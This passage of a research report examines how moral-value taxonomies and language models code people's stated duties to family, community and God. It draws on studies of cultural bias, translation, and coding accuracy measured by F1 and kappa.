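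Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality-as-cooperation treats moral rules as evolved solutions to problems that recur when people live together. Its seven categories are family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property.

ValuePrism, a dataset from 2023, differs in that a language model wrote its labels. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took 31,000 situations that people had typed into an earlier demonstration program and asked GPT-4, a leading model at the time, which values, rights and duties bore on each. It produced 218,000 entries, including about 4,200 distinct values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties. The researchers define a duty as a reason to act whether or not one wants to, which can arise from a relationship or a social role. This definition fits the son's situation unusually well.

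Sorensen and colleagues had people check these entries. Three annotators unanimously approved 91% of a sample, and crowdworkers who could add missing entries did so only 0.35% of the time. Responses from another 613 annotators of varied backgrounds did not differ significantly between groups, but all of these annotators lived in the United States, so the study doesn't show what readers in other countries would have found missing. The researchers also looked for 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found 97.5% of them. They describe no matching test for duties, although the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights contains a suitable list, which includes the duties to respect one's parents at all times and to support them when they are in need.

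### Three statements under five lists

The codes below follow the published definitions as closely as possible, and another careful coder might choose differently in places.

| List | The son's care | The farmer's milk | The woman's fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Care; perhaps loyalty or authority | Care or equality; perhaps loyalty | Authority or purity |
| Schwartz's ten values | Benevolence, conformity | Benevolence; perhaps universalism | Tradition; perhaps conformity |
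| Shweder's three ethics | Community | Community | Divinity |
| Morality-as-cooperation | Family | Group; perhaps reciprocity | No clear place; deference at a stretch |
| ValuePrism | A duty to care for one's mother | A duty to share with neighbours | A duty to obey God |

Of the lists, Moral Foundations Theory is the most likely to lead to the first two duties being classed as harm or fairness. Its definition of care is about avoiding emotional and physical damage to another individual, which bases the duty on the mother's vulnerability and leaves out the son's position. Equality means equal treatment and equal outcomes for individuals, but the farmer keeps the milk of his first cow, so his duty is probably not about equal shares. Loyalty seems closer, but its definition includes competing with outgroups, which he didn't mention.

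Under morality-as-cooperation, a coder who picks reciprocity for the farmer's comment also adds something he didn't say, that he expected anything back. The scheme suits the son's comment well, because "family" records that his duty is to his family without assigning a reason, so at worst it omits his reason.

Most of the lists have a category that fits the woman who fasts, but the reason it implies is often different from hers. The authority foundation includes deference to legitimate authorities, and she would surely count God as one. But its definition adds that people see such deference as a source of stability and a defence against chaos, which has little to do with a fast that nobody else knows about. Schwartz's tradition category would attribute her fast to custom rather than God's command. A convert who fasts against her whole family's customs would get the same label.

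A psychologist could use these theories to explain people's judgments without claiming to report their reasons. Perhaps the son looks after his mother because evolution gave people an intuition of care, whatever reason he gives. If so, coding his sentence under care would be a fair way to study him. But a public consultation is meant to find out what people think is right and why, so a hypothesis about what causes their answers can't replace the answers.

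Shweder's list is the best at distinguishing the reasons for duties, since it has one ethic in which roles create them and another in which God or a sacred order does. But it puts the son and the farmer under one heading, "community", so an analyst could miss that the son's duty is to his mother in particular, while the farmer's extends to neighbours and perhaps to anyone.

ValuePrism's labels look best in the table, partly because a free-text label can follow the sentence closely. But the method is less suited to testimony, because it lists whatever considerations might bear on a situation, regardless of what the speaker said. For the situation "Gambling with my boss", the smaller model that Sorensen and colleagues trained on the dataset listed both a duty to maintain a professional relationship with the boss and autonomy. If someone entered only "caring for my mother", the output might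 well include both the son's duty and his autonomy, even though he asserted the duty and denied the autonomy.

### What accuracy figures measure

In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models apply lists like these. They assembled 16 datasets for four theories: moral foundations, Schwartz's values, morality-as-cooperation and philosopher Bernard Gert's "common morality". Gert's list has ten rules meant to prevent harm, including "Do your duty". The main models were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, both well behind current models. A text could receive no label, one label or several.

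Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the annotators'.

| Theory | Texts | Best result with the MoVa prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Reddit comments | F1 of 0.43 for authority and 0.38 for purity |
| Moral foundations | Social norms unlike those used to train rival models | Accuracy 0.60 |
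| Schwartz's values | Arguments by Americans | Average F1 of 0.44 |
| Schwartz's values | Chatbot answers unlike those used to train rival models | Accuracy 0.87 |
| Schwartz's values | Social scenarios | Accuracy 0.64 |
| Common morality | Clear moral choices | F1 from 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the rule |

The model's scores on the Reddit comments depended heavily on how the request was framed. When it judged one foundation at a time, it scored 0.21 for authority and 0.14 for purity. When it judged all five together, the scores rose to the figures in the table. Chen and colleagues think this is because moral concerns tend to occur together, so knowing about one helps the model judge the next. A further test supports this: giving the model its own labels for the other four foundations before asking about the fifth brought similar gains. The fasting woman would probably be classified under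 authority and purity, so a team that asked about one foundation at a time would have done worse at finding people like her, even with the same model, list and comments.

All these scores compare the model with people who used the same list. They can reveal misclassification, in Mushkani's sense, but they can't show whether the list was suitable. One passage in the collection describes the Dogon of West Africa, who give open harmony absolute priority in the village and mute their differences. The annotators labelled it "group" and the model gave it the same label, so this counts as a success. But the label would also fit a passage about patriotism, or one about Yan Ying's soup, in which differences are essential. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data are mostly English and their theories come from Western moral traditions. Interviews and ethnographies are harder to classify accurately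 than these averages suggest.

Even with a category for duty, annotators and a model can still disagree about whether someone has breached one. In another example, someone promises a grandfather that they will take care of his dog, then discovers they are allergic and finds the dog a new home. The annotators labeled this a breach of "Do your duty" and the model did not. The disagreement was about whether somebody else can fulfill the duty, which is also the difference between the son and the hired nurse.

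### Family duty in the Q-sort study

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) published 140 moral statements with a full set of labels in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, so readers can see how sentences that state a duty outright were categorized. In their Q-sort, 35 people and 12 language models ranked all the statements by how much priority each deserved, with a fixed number of places at each level. Each statement is labeled with exactly one of Schwartz's nineteen refined values and can also have several tags from Moral Foundations Theory and from a longer list based on morality-as-cooperation.

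Zheng and colleagues tagged the statement "Personal autonomy should not be used as an excuse to ignore obligations to dependants" with care, kinship and reciprocity, though a coder who went by keywords might have tagged it with autonomy. They used the tags liberty, fairness and autonomy for the next statement in their list, which is about following one's conscience under social pressure. The tags for the first statement are sensible on the whole and do not recast duty as autonomy.

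Its Schwartz label is more doubtful. This statement shares the label "Benevolence-Caring" with two others, one about a special duty to support family members and one about not abandoning dependants. Zheng and colleagues describe Benevolence-Caring as devotion to the welfare of close others. But the statement about family says that the duty holds even when it is inconvenient. Devotion is a different reason from duty, since a reluctant son could have the duty without feeling devoted.

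The kinship tag is applied inconsistently. Four of the ten statements with this tag are not about family, including one about comforting a close friend and one about ignoring someone else's pain. The statement about honouring ancestors is tagged loyalty, authority and group loyalty, but not kinship. In the Analects, a child's duties to a parent continue through burial and sacrifice, but these tags seem to class duties to dead parents as duties to the group rather than to family.

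The choice of statements matters more than the tags, which are mainly used to check coverage and interpret the results and do not change anyone's ranking. One statement is that family members should not blindly cover up each other's serious crimes. This is close to the governor's position in the case of the stolen sheep, and no statement expresses Confucius's. None of the 140 statements expresses a duty to God either. Those on religion are about not mocking other people's practices, freedom to choose one's beliefs and the value of rituals, so the woman who fasts could rank them all without being able to say that God commands her to fast.

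Zheng and colleagues also extended the cooperation list from Curry's seven categories to 17 tags. Autonomy, one of the additions, applies to 21 statements, compared with ten for kinship. These counts depend on which statements the researchers wrote and how they labelled them, so they aren't evidence that people care twice as much about autonomy as about kinship.

### What each choice costs

A fixed list is useful mainly for comparing countries and tracking changes over time, but using the same list everywhere doesn't guarantee that the results are comparable. Atari and colleagues cite a study of 27 countries in which scores on a short version of the older foundations questionnaire were not comparable enough for these purposes. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* (2019) found support for the five foundations in data from 30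 societies, though the connections between statements and foundations varied. Atari and colleagues object that this analysis sorted all the societies into two groups. The relations among the foundations also seem to vary. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, the foundations form two clusters in the United States and only one in Morocco. Even if 40% of answers in both countries fell under "care", the word might mean something different in each.

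Researchers can instead draw the categories from people's answers. Atari and two colleagues did something similar in Iran, building a model of moral values from the ground up after the older questionnaire performed poorly. Filial duty can then get its own heading wherever people mention it often. But a list made in Iran won't match one made in Brazil, and somebody has to decide which headings correspond. Much also depends on who chooses the categories, so some projects would have the communities concerned write the codebook. Even without a preset list, a language model that drafts headings from English translations could easily produce "elder wellbeing" instead of "filial duty".

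Giving each statement a single label produces percentages that add up to 100, which are easy to compare. It also forces a choice between categories when a statement fits more than one, as with the filial wishes for money in Anthropic's interviews. Even statements that psychologists wrote to measure one thing often seem to involve several. Chen and colleagues' model assigned more than one moral concern to 4 of 30 items in the older foundations questionnaire, 12 of 42 in Curry's and 17 of 40 in one of Schwartz's.

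When coders can give a statement several labels, the totals depend on how freely they assign them. The 140 statements in the Q-sort study have 239 foundation tags, with 54% of statements tagged as fairness and 51% as care. A stricter team might report far lower figures for the same statements, and nobody could compare the two sets of results without knowing both teams' rules. Additional labels also don't help if the right one is missing. A coder can tag the son's case as care, loyalty and authority and still not record his reason, "because I am her son".

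The size of a residual code is useful if researchers report it separately for each language or group, because a large residual in one place suggests that the list was made for somewhere else. But the code complicates the percentages, which can be calculated from all answers or only from those that fitted the list. Suppose 40% of all answers in each of two countries fall under "care", and the residual is 2% in the first country and 20% in the second. Among the answers that fitted the list, care makes up 41% in the first and 50% in the second. Without a residual code, this problem is hidden because every answer goes under some heading, however poor the match.

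A residual code such as "other" also misses most recasting, because coders use it only when no label seems to fit, and "care" does seem to fit a man who looks after his mother. The codebook would need either a rule that a label fits only if it gives the speaker's own reason, or separate fields for what people do and why. With separate fields, the team can still compare the number of people who care for their parents across countries, and it also keeps the son's reason. But the team then has to code every answer twice, and it still needs a list of reasons.

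## Choosing the model and the working language

Once a team has its list of labels, it has to choose a model to apply them and a language for the model to work in. Much of the evidence about models comes from studies that ask them to give moral opinions or guess other people's. Coding differs from these tasks because the text already contains the view to be labeled. A model coding what a Moroccan wrote doesn't have to supply a view, as it would if it were answering a questionnaire as a citizen of Morocco.

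### Guessing what a country values

For *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024 to estimate how people in 48 countries would answer the questionnaire on the six moral foundations. They compared the estimates with real answers from 90,802 people. The models rated each statement ten times, on a scale from one to five, as an "average citizen" of each country would. One statement, which the researchers quote in La Nación's *Los LLM como ChatGPT suelen priorizar los valores morales occidentales*, is that the human body should be treated as a temple.

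The models overestimated the overall moral concern of some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated that of Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among the separate foundations, they especially overestimated care and underestimated purity. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the gaps were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. He gives the direction of the errors but not their size, so a typical estimate could have been off by a tenth of a point or a whole point.

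The researchers also surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries in their own languages and put the questions to the models in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations. The same pattern appeared with a morality-as-cooperation questionnaire covering 63 countries.

Part of the gap in overall concern may come from the survey method. People in some countries agree more readily with survey statements, whatever their content, which raises their scores on every moral concern. A model that doesn't imitate this habit will seem to underestimate moral concern in those countries. Readier agreement is a weaker explanation for the contrast between care and purity, because it should raise both. The main sample was also recruited online, so it may contain too many educated and globally connected people. If they care less about purity than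 their neighbours do, the true error on purity is larger than the study found.

In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with models. A consultation that collects real people's answers already follows this advice, but the model's assumptions may still affect how it processes those answers.

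### From guesses to codes

A coder who reads an unclear answer has to rely on what people usually mean. Suppose that in some community, 60 of every 100 people who write about looking after a parent have duty in mind, and 40 have the parent's welfare in mind. A model trained mostly on Western text might code unclear answers as if the split were 20 to 80.

One respondent writes, "Of course I look after my mother." If a dutiful person is twice as likely to write this as a concerned one, the correct odds of duty to concern rise from 60 to 40 to 120 to 40, which makes duty 75% likely. The model starts at 20 to 80 and reaches only 40 to 80, so it puts duty at 33% and picks "care". Another respondent adds "because I am her son", which a dutiful person might be twenty times as likely to write. The model's odds are then 400 to 80, so it picks duty despite its wrong starting odds.

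Judging by this example, whose numbers are invented, a model's bias probably causes the most errors on short and vague answers, which are common in public consultations. A model can also miscode a clear answer if it uses a label in a different sense from the people whose answers it is coding.

A direct test would be to give one model both tasks for the same countries and see whether the errors match. None of the studies described here does that. GPT-4, which was used in the guessing study, also coded 16,123 Reddit comments in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (2024), with an F1 of 0.53 for care. That score measures how well it found care in those comments, but not whether it reads too much care into what Moroccans write.

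### Asking in the local language

Aksoy (2024) gave four models the six-foundation questionnaire in eight languages, including Arabic, Farsi and Chinese, and found that their answers varied significantly between languages. A model that reads and writes Arabic may adopt some of the moral outlook of Arabic speakers without being told to, but variation alone doesn't show that the answers move towards those of each language's speakers.

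Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested one model, gpt-4o-mini. They took questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart that ask whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion or abortion can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For each country, they asked the model each question ten times in every language the survey had used there and averaged the answers. If a country had several survey languages, they weighted each language's average by its share of the questionnaires.

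They measured the distance between two countries by taking the difference between their scores on each question, squaring the differences, averaging them and taking the square root. For example, if one country scores 8, 7 and 8 on three questions and another scores 2, 3 and 4, the differences are 6, 4 and 4, and the distance is about 4.8. If the model's scores are 7, 7 and 8 for the first country and 5, 5 and 6 for the second, every difference is 2, so the distance is also 2. The model's scores still place the first country higher on every question, but they understate the distance between the countries by more than half.

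Vicario and colleagues found this kind of compression mainly between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The model's answers matched the survey most closely in English-speaking and Western European countries.

The effect depended on the subject. On cheating and bribery, the model condemned nearly everything in every language and was stricter than most populations. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce and euthanasia, its answers clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did. The paper interprets negative deviations as stricter judgments on abortion and divorce but as more accepting ones on the death penalty and prostitution. This makes the direction of some shifts unclear, but it doesn't affect the finding that the answers were compressed.

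So switching to the local language changes a model's answers, but a team can't count on it to make them reflect local morality. When the model codes responses, the main risk would again be with vague ones. It might give respondents from two countries the same label because it applies a similar assumption to both.

### Instruction tuning

Developers first train most chat models to predict text, then use *instruction tuning* to teach them to follow requests and give answers that people prefer. In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning to test whether it makes models worse at judging unfamiliar customs.

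A model represents every sentence as a long list of numbers. Ramezani and Xu gave the models several thousand short descriptions of actions that English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain had labelled right or wrong, and found the direction in those numbers that best separates the two. They then gave the models scenes of everyday manners from 75 countries without naming the country. In one scene, acceptable in Lebanon, a guest hands over a bouquet with both hands. For each acceptable custom, they measured how far its representation pointed towards "right" and how strongly the model tended to reject it.

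| Model | Correlation before tuning | Correlation after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.295 | −0.286 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.302 | −0.545 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | −0.397 | −0.635 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.498 | −0.696 |
| Gemma-2 2B | −0.095 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.045 | −0.274 |

A correlation near −1 means that the model rejects the customs it represents as less right and accepts the others. The correlation grew stronger with tuning in four of the six models. The models represented customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia as most right, and those from South Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa as least right.

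The correlations show which customs a model gets wrong, not how many, so they don't prove that the untuned models are better judges. Ramezani and Xu also shifted the representations of customs in LLaMA-2 13B towards "right", after which the model rejected fewer acceptable customs but accepted more unacceptable ones. One would expect this if the direction reflected partly a general tendency to approve and only partly a Western idea of ethics. The customs are mostly matters of etiquette, all the prompts were in English, and the models are small and several generations old.

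A team that wants a model to apply a codebook needs one that follows instructions. If the effect carries over to coding, such a model might treat a respondent's account of obeying an uncle as a complaint about the uncle. The study gives a reason to check for such errors, but it didn't test for them.

### Local models and cultural personas

The evidence so far suggests that a common remedy, using a model from the respondents' own country, changes less than one might hope. Jurnalul's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică clară* describes a test in which The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models, including DeepSeek's. Nearly all of them gave progressive and secular answers, some more so than Sweden's population. Many Chinese models avoid subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, but their answers on civil rights and same-sex marriage are often much like those of American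 models.

The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on texts from before 1931. It was markedly more conservative, although still less traditional than the prevailing values in some Latin American and African countries. The choice of training text can therefore greatly affect a model's values, and buyers can infer little about that choice from where a company is based. *Faithful or evasive*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate political texts, cites a cross-cultural evaluation with a similar finding, in which models grouped more by how their developers aligned them than by nationality.

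These results, too, measure opinions. A Chinese model might answer questions about divorce much as Swedes do and still recognise an idiom about parents that an American model misses. It might also handle complaints about local officials badly if its developers trained it to avoid the subject. A team would have to test both models on its own material.

The other remedy is a *cultural persona*, an instruction to answer as someone from a given country. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao et al., 2024) tested this with OpenAI's models on survey questions for 107 countries and territories. With the more recent models, the persona brought answers closer to the local population's in 71 to 81% of the countries and territories, but not in the rest. Zewail and colleagues also had their models answer as the average citizen, and the models still made the errors described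 above.

In *Beyond English*, Cheng and Hale (2026) coded texts with a prompt that told the model it was a native Chinese speaker and a social science annotator, and asked it to consider the Chinese cultural context of each text. The model still often labelled filial piety only as care, where Chinese readers tended to choose authority. The study had no comparison prompt without the persona, so we can't tell whether the persona helped a little or not at all.

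A persona can also cause the opposite mistake. If it leads a model to treat Chinese respondents as filial, the model may code a daughter's answer as duty when she looks after her father because she likes his company. A persona based on the average citizen is a poor guide to any one respondent, particularly one whose views differ from those of the people around them.

### Translating first or coding the original

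Cheng and Hale compared two ways to code Chinese text for five moral foundations. The first was to translate the text with Google Translate and apply tools built for English. The second was to code the Chinese directly, with a Chinese moral dictionary or a multilingual language model. They used the older list of foundations, which has a single category for fairness and uses "sanctity" for purity.

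They used three sets of texts: 90 short descriptions of moral violations from American psychology, which they translated by hand; 1,453 scenarios by 202 Chinese writers; and a sample of sentences from four Chinese websites, mostly news. The website sentences are the closest to public testimony, since nobody wrote them to illustrate a theory. Human readers assigned each of these sentences one correct label, and a tool that gave several labels counted as correct if any of them matched.

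After translation, the best tool was Mformer, an English classifier, with an average F1 of 0.47. The Chinese dictionary scored 0.43. Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, reached 0.53 on the original Chinese with three examples in its prompt. Cheng and Hale then *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, on labelled English texts and machine translations of them into Chinese. This raised the score to 0.74.

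| Foundation | Random guessing | Translation, then Mformer | Original, Llama with examples | Original, fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Loyalty | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Authority | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Sanctity | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

Translation reduced performance most on loyalty, where Mformer scored slightly below random guessing. Every method performed poorly on authority and sanctity, although the sanctity scores are based on only about 50 sentences. These three foundations are also the most likely to cover a respondent's duties to parents, community or God. A team that relied on an average F1 of 0.74 would therefore be overconfident about the answers that are easiest to recast as rights, harm or autonomy.

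The advantage of the original also depends on how one counts unlabelled sentences. Llama could decline to give a label, while Mformer always gave one. The fine-tuned Llama labelled 72% of the sentences, so its 75% accuracy must refer only to those it labelled. Multiplying the two figures gives the number of correct labels per 100 sentences.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
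| Translation, then Mformer | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Original, Llama with examples | 43 | 37 | 20 |
| Original, fine-tuned Llama | 54 | 18 | 28 |

On this count, the fine-tuned model found only four more correct labels than the translation method, but it made far fewer errors. That is a considerable benefit because a person can read the 28 sentences left without a label, but would have to check all of Mformer's labels to find the 50 wrong ones.

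Another weakness of the comparison is that the two methods differ in model as well as language, because Cheng and Hale never ran Llama on the English translations. Some of Llama's lead may come from its being larger and newer than Mformer. It remains an open question how much a team loses by translating when the same model codes both versions.

Their reading of 100 mislabelled texts is better evidence that translation itself does harm, because no coder could have recovered the moral point from some of the translations. In one text, Google Translate translated word for word a Chinese phrase for faking an accident to claim compensation. In another, a verb that meant favouring someone became "look towards". In a third, a euphemism for the conduct of civil servants disappeared in English.

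### Filial piety without translation

Coding the original Chinese text removed many of these errors, but not the one about filial piety. Llama apparently processed those sentences correctly as being about looking after parents, and labeled them as care. This is consistent with the guessing study, where GPT models overestimated care, though the models and tasks differ.

The codebook may explain the result just as well. The prompt defined care by kindness, gentleness and nurturance, and authority by leadership, deference to prestigious figures and respect for traditions. Neither definition mentions parents. A model that follows them closely would reasonably label a son's care for his mother as care, while Chinese readers can add what they know about xiao. Adding a line to the definition of authority might have removed much of the disagreement, but Cheng and Hale didn't try that.

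"Authority" is not obviously the right answer either. Annotators had first coded the news sentences under China's official "core socialist values", such as patriotism and friendship. Five Chinese readers with postgraduate degrees then assigned categories of action to moral foundations by majority vote. Each sentence's label therefore reflects a decision about its category, and two of the five readers may have disagreed with that decision. "Authority" preserves the parent's standing but, like "obeys parents", can make xiao look like simple obedience. If the codebook had included a heading for family duty, neither the readers nor the model would have had to make this choice.

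Extra training didn't reliably help with such cases. When Cheng and Hale fine-tuned Llama on up to 1,000 labelled Chinese sentences, its scores for care, fairness and sanctity fell and did not recover. They also repeated the main experiment on about 500 Italian tweets about immigration. Fine-tuning on English labels and their Italian translations, the method that had worked best in Chinese, cut the average F1 from 0.46 to 0.27 and the score for loyalty from 0.57 to 0.04. A team that fine-tunes a model for one language should not assume that the same method will work in another.

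### One word through English and back

The Chinese verb xiaoshun (孝顺) shows how a translator's choice can determine which code a statement receives. It joins xiao to shun, "to go along with", and is the everyday word for being a good child to one's parents. Suppose the son writes 我孝顺母亲,因为我是她儿子 ("I am xiaoshun to my mother because I am her son"). A translator could defend at least three English versions of the first half, and each becomes a different Chinese sentence when translated back.

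| English version | A natural translation back | What the Chinese now says | Likely code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am filial to my mother" | 我孝顺母亲 | The same as before | Authority, care or both |
| "I take good care of my mother" | 我把母亲照顾得很好 | I look after her well | Care |
| "I obey my mother" | 我听母亲的话 | I do as she tells me | Authority |

The second version is the most natural English, and a translator who wants a readable text would probably choose it. But when it is translated back into Chinese, its verb becomes zhaogu, which is also used for looking after a patient or a pet. This loses the respect that Confucius thought separates xiao from feeding dogs and horses. The third version makes a grown man sound like an obedient child.

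Xiao survives translation into English and back because dictionaries pair it with "filial." But an English-speaking coder, whose label depends on the English, may have only a vague idea of what "filial" requires. Translating back can also hide a loss of meaning. Given "I take good care of my mother," the software might produce xiaoshun, since Chinese speakers often use that word for such sons, and the original sentence would then seem to have come through intact.

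In all three versions the son says "because I am her son", so a coder who records reasons separately from actions could identify his duty from any of them. But many people would leave that reason out, because the verb already implies it to a Chinese reader. When they do, translating xiaoshun as "take good care of" removes the only sign of duty in the sentence.

### Which language to use

A team that codes answers in their original language still has to choose a language for its instructions. For the small Llama model, English instructions worked better on Chinese news, with an F1 of 0.53 against 0.42 for Chinese instructions. Fine-tuning on English and Chinese labels nearly closed the gap. With a larger version of the same model, Chinese instructions worked better, with an F1 of 0.60 against 0.51 for English. The better choice probably depends on the model, and a team can easily find it by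 trying both languages on a few hundred answers.

In *Beyond English*, Cheng and Hale also recommend asking about one foundation at a time. But Chen and colleagues found that a model was about twice as good at finding authority in English Reddit comments when it judged all the foundations together. Cheng and Hale's advice draws on work with an older kind of classifier and may not apply to a chat model, so here too it is safer to run a small trial than to follow a general rule.

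Translation still lets a single team read every answer, discuss hard cases together and apply one codebook consistently. If nobody on the team reads Chinese, coding the original answers means accepting labels the team cannot check.

For Chinese, the evidence favours coding the original and keeping a translation beside it for readers who need one. But Chinese is among the languages that models handle best. A model may process Zulu or Wolof poorly, but machine translation is limited by the same shortage of text, so translating first may only move the error to a step where the coder can't see it. There is little published evidence for such languages, and a team will need speakers to code a sample before it relies on either method.

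## How accurately models code moral and religious content

Several research teams have compared models' coding of moral or religious material with people's coding, and all found many errors, but it is harder to tell how many of these are recasting. Suppose that careful readers code "I fast because God commands it" as "religious duty". Leaving this label off is an omission, and adding "family" is a misclassification, but recasting means replacing "religious duty" with a label such as "personal choice". Most of the studies below checked each label separately, so they can't show what replaced a missing one.

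### F1 and kappa

Suppose a team's readers find religious duty in ten of 100 answers. A model applies that label to twelve answers, including six of the readers' ten.

| | Model applies the label | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers find religious duty | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Readers do not | 6 | 84 | 90 |

The model matches the readers on 90 answers, so its accuracy is 90%. But a model that never used the label would also be right 90 times. A team therefore learns little from accuracy about how well a model applies a rare label, and mentions of duties to God or to ancestors are often rare in answers to questions about something else.

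F1 combines *precision*, the share of the model's labels that are correct (here 6 of 12, or 0.50), and *recall*, the share of the correct cases that the model labelled (here 6 of 10, or 0.60). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 0.55. When the two numbers are far apart, F1 stays close to the lower one, so a model can't score well by labelling everything. A model that labelled all 100 answers would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.10, and its F1 would be only 0.18. The model that never used the label would score 0.

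*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance. The readers use the label for 10% of answers and the model for 12%. If their choices were unrelated, they would on average both apply it to 1.2% of answers and both withhold it from 79.2%, agreeing on 80.4% by chance. They actually agree on 90%, which is 9.6 points above chance out of a possible 19.6, so kappa is 0.49.

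F1 takes one coder's labels as correct, while kappa treats both coders alike, so the two scores are not interchangeable. The model's F1 and kappa for religious duty would be the same whether it gave the four answers it missed no label or coded them as "personal choice".

### Fate in Japanese hospital interviews

*Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers* (Sakaguchi, Sakama and Watari, 2025) compared ChatGPT with a human analyst on 30 Japanese-language interviews with patients and health workers about "sacred moments" in medical care. The researchers gave ChatGPT one transcript at a time and asked for a thematic analysis, without supplying a list of themes. They ran this prompt three times, then asked for two other standard types of analysis, grounded theory and a framework approach.

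They report over 80% agreement between ChatGPT and the analyst on descriptive themes such as "building relationships", but only about 30% on two themes that they consider culturally embedded. One was "fate", as in the remark that some things are fated however hard people try. The other covered people who found the question difficult or had never had a sacred moment. The table shows how many of the 30 interviews ChatGPT found each theme in.

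| Theme | General prompt, three runs | Grounded theory | Framework approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal experience of a sacred moment | 28 to 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Building relationships | 26 to 28 | 26 | 25 |
| Shared time | 3 to 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Difficult to answer, no such experience | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for fate are hard to reconcile with 30% agreement. According to Sakaguchi and colleagues, both culturally embedded themes turned up in fewer than three interviews. If the analyst found fate in two interviews and ChatGPT found it in none, they agreed on the other 28, or 93%. Among the interviews where at least one of them found it, they agreed on none. The figure is "below 30%" in the results section, which is compatible with zero, but "approximately 30%" in the abstract. It is best read as a rough statement that agreement was poor.

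The 80% figure also doesn't account for agreement by chance. ChatGPT found the most common themes in nearly every interview. If the analyst also found one of them in 28 of the 30, the two would agree on about 88% of interviews by chance alone. Kappa would have corrected for this, but the researchers could not calculate it because the analyst had not recorded which themes were present in each interview. The researchers instead compared how often each theme occurred overall, so ChatGPT and the analyst could agree on a theme's frequency while finding it in different interviews.

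The analyst was one of the paper's authors and had conducted some of the interviews, so she knew things about the speakers that ChatGPT could not get from a transcript. The standard is largely one person's reading, although a second researcher recoded a fifth of the material and some participants checked the preliminary findings.

The study shows that ChatGPT left out fate. The open prompt may partly explain this, since an analyst can pass over a single remark about fate without misunderstanding it. Turning such remarks into a theme about coping or acceptance might have been recasting, but the study does not trace how ChatGPT handled them. The paper calls the model GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4o in others, and both are well behind current models.

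### Rituals in 73 cultures

In a much larger test, *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 567 excerpts from anthropologists' descriptions of rituals in 73 cultures. A seventh model, which could search the web, received only details such as the ritual's name and the source. The models had to code 121 features, each with a definition and a set of options.

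One expert had coded almost all of the first 115 features. The models' average F1 against that coding ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3.1 at the top and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.39. The best models scored above 0.60 on features that ethnographers usually state outright, such as whether a ritual was a funeral or included dancing, but scores fell below 0.30 on features a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort or emotional arousal.

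The other six features were things people do in unison, including singing, dancing and praying. Two people coded each excerpt for these features, so the researchers could measure human agreement. The pairs agreed 89% of the time, but most of the features are absent from most rituals, so they would often agree by chance. Their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57. It was 0.92 for singing and 0.25 for general movement. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.23.

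The choice of models explains part of that gap. Llama 3.2, a very small model, wrongly reported a feature in more than 98% of the cases where it was absent. A coder that nearly always answers "present" has a kappa near zero with any other coder, so including it lowers the average. Goodall and colleagues also compare people's kappa of 0.92 for singing with the best model's F1 of 0.75, but the two measures are on different scales. Their finding that models also struggle with features people disagree on is plausible, but it comes from only six features.

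People and models tended to make opposite errors. The human coders wrongly reported a feature in 4% of the cases where it was absent, but missed it in 51% of the cases where it was present. Most models over-reported features, although the better ones were more balanced. Longer excerpts made over-reporting worse, which matters for long interviews. A model that reads several pages has more chances to find a phrase that seems to fit a label.

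Much of this is misclassification, with models assigning labels that do not belong. The features describe a ritual's purpose, what happens in it and how it feels, but not whether participants see it as a duty, a right or a choice. The excerpts are also in the ethnographer's words. A model that missed a prayer in them would probably do no better with a worshipper's own account, but the study can't show whether it would recast the worshipper's duty as a preference.

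### Missing loyalty and sanctity

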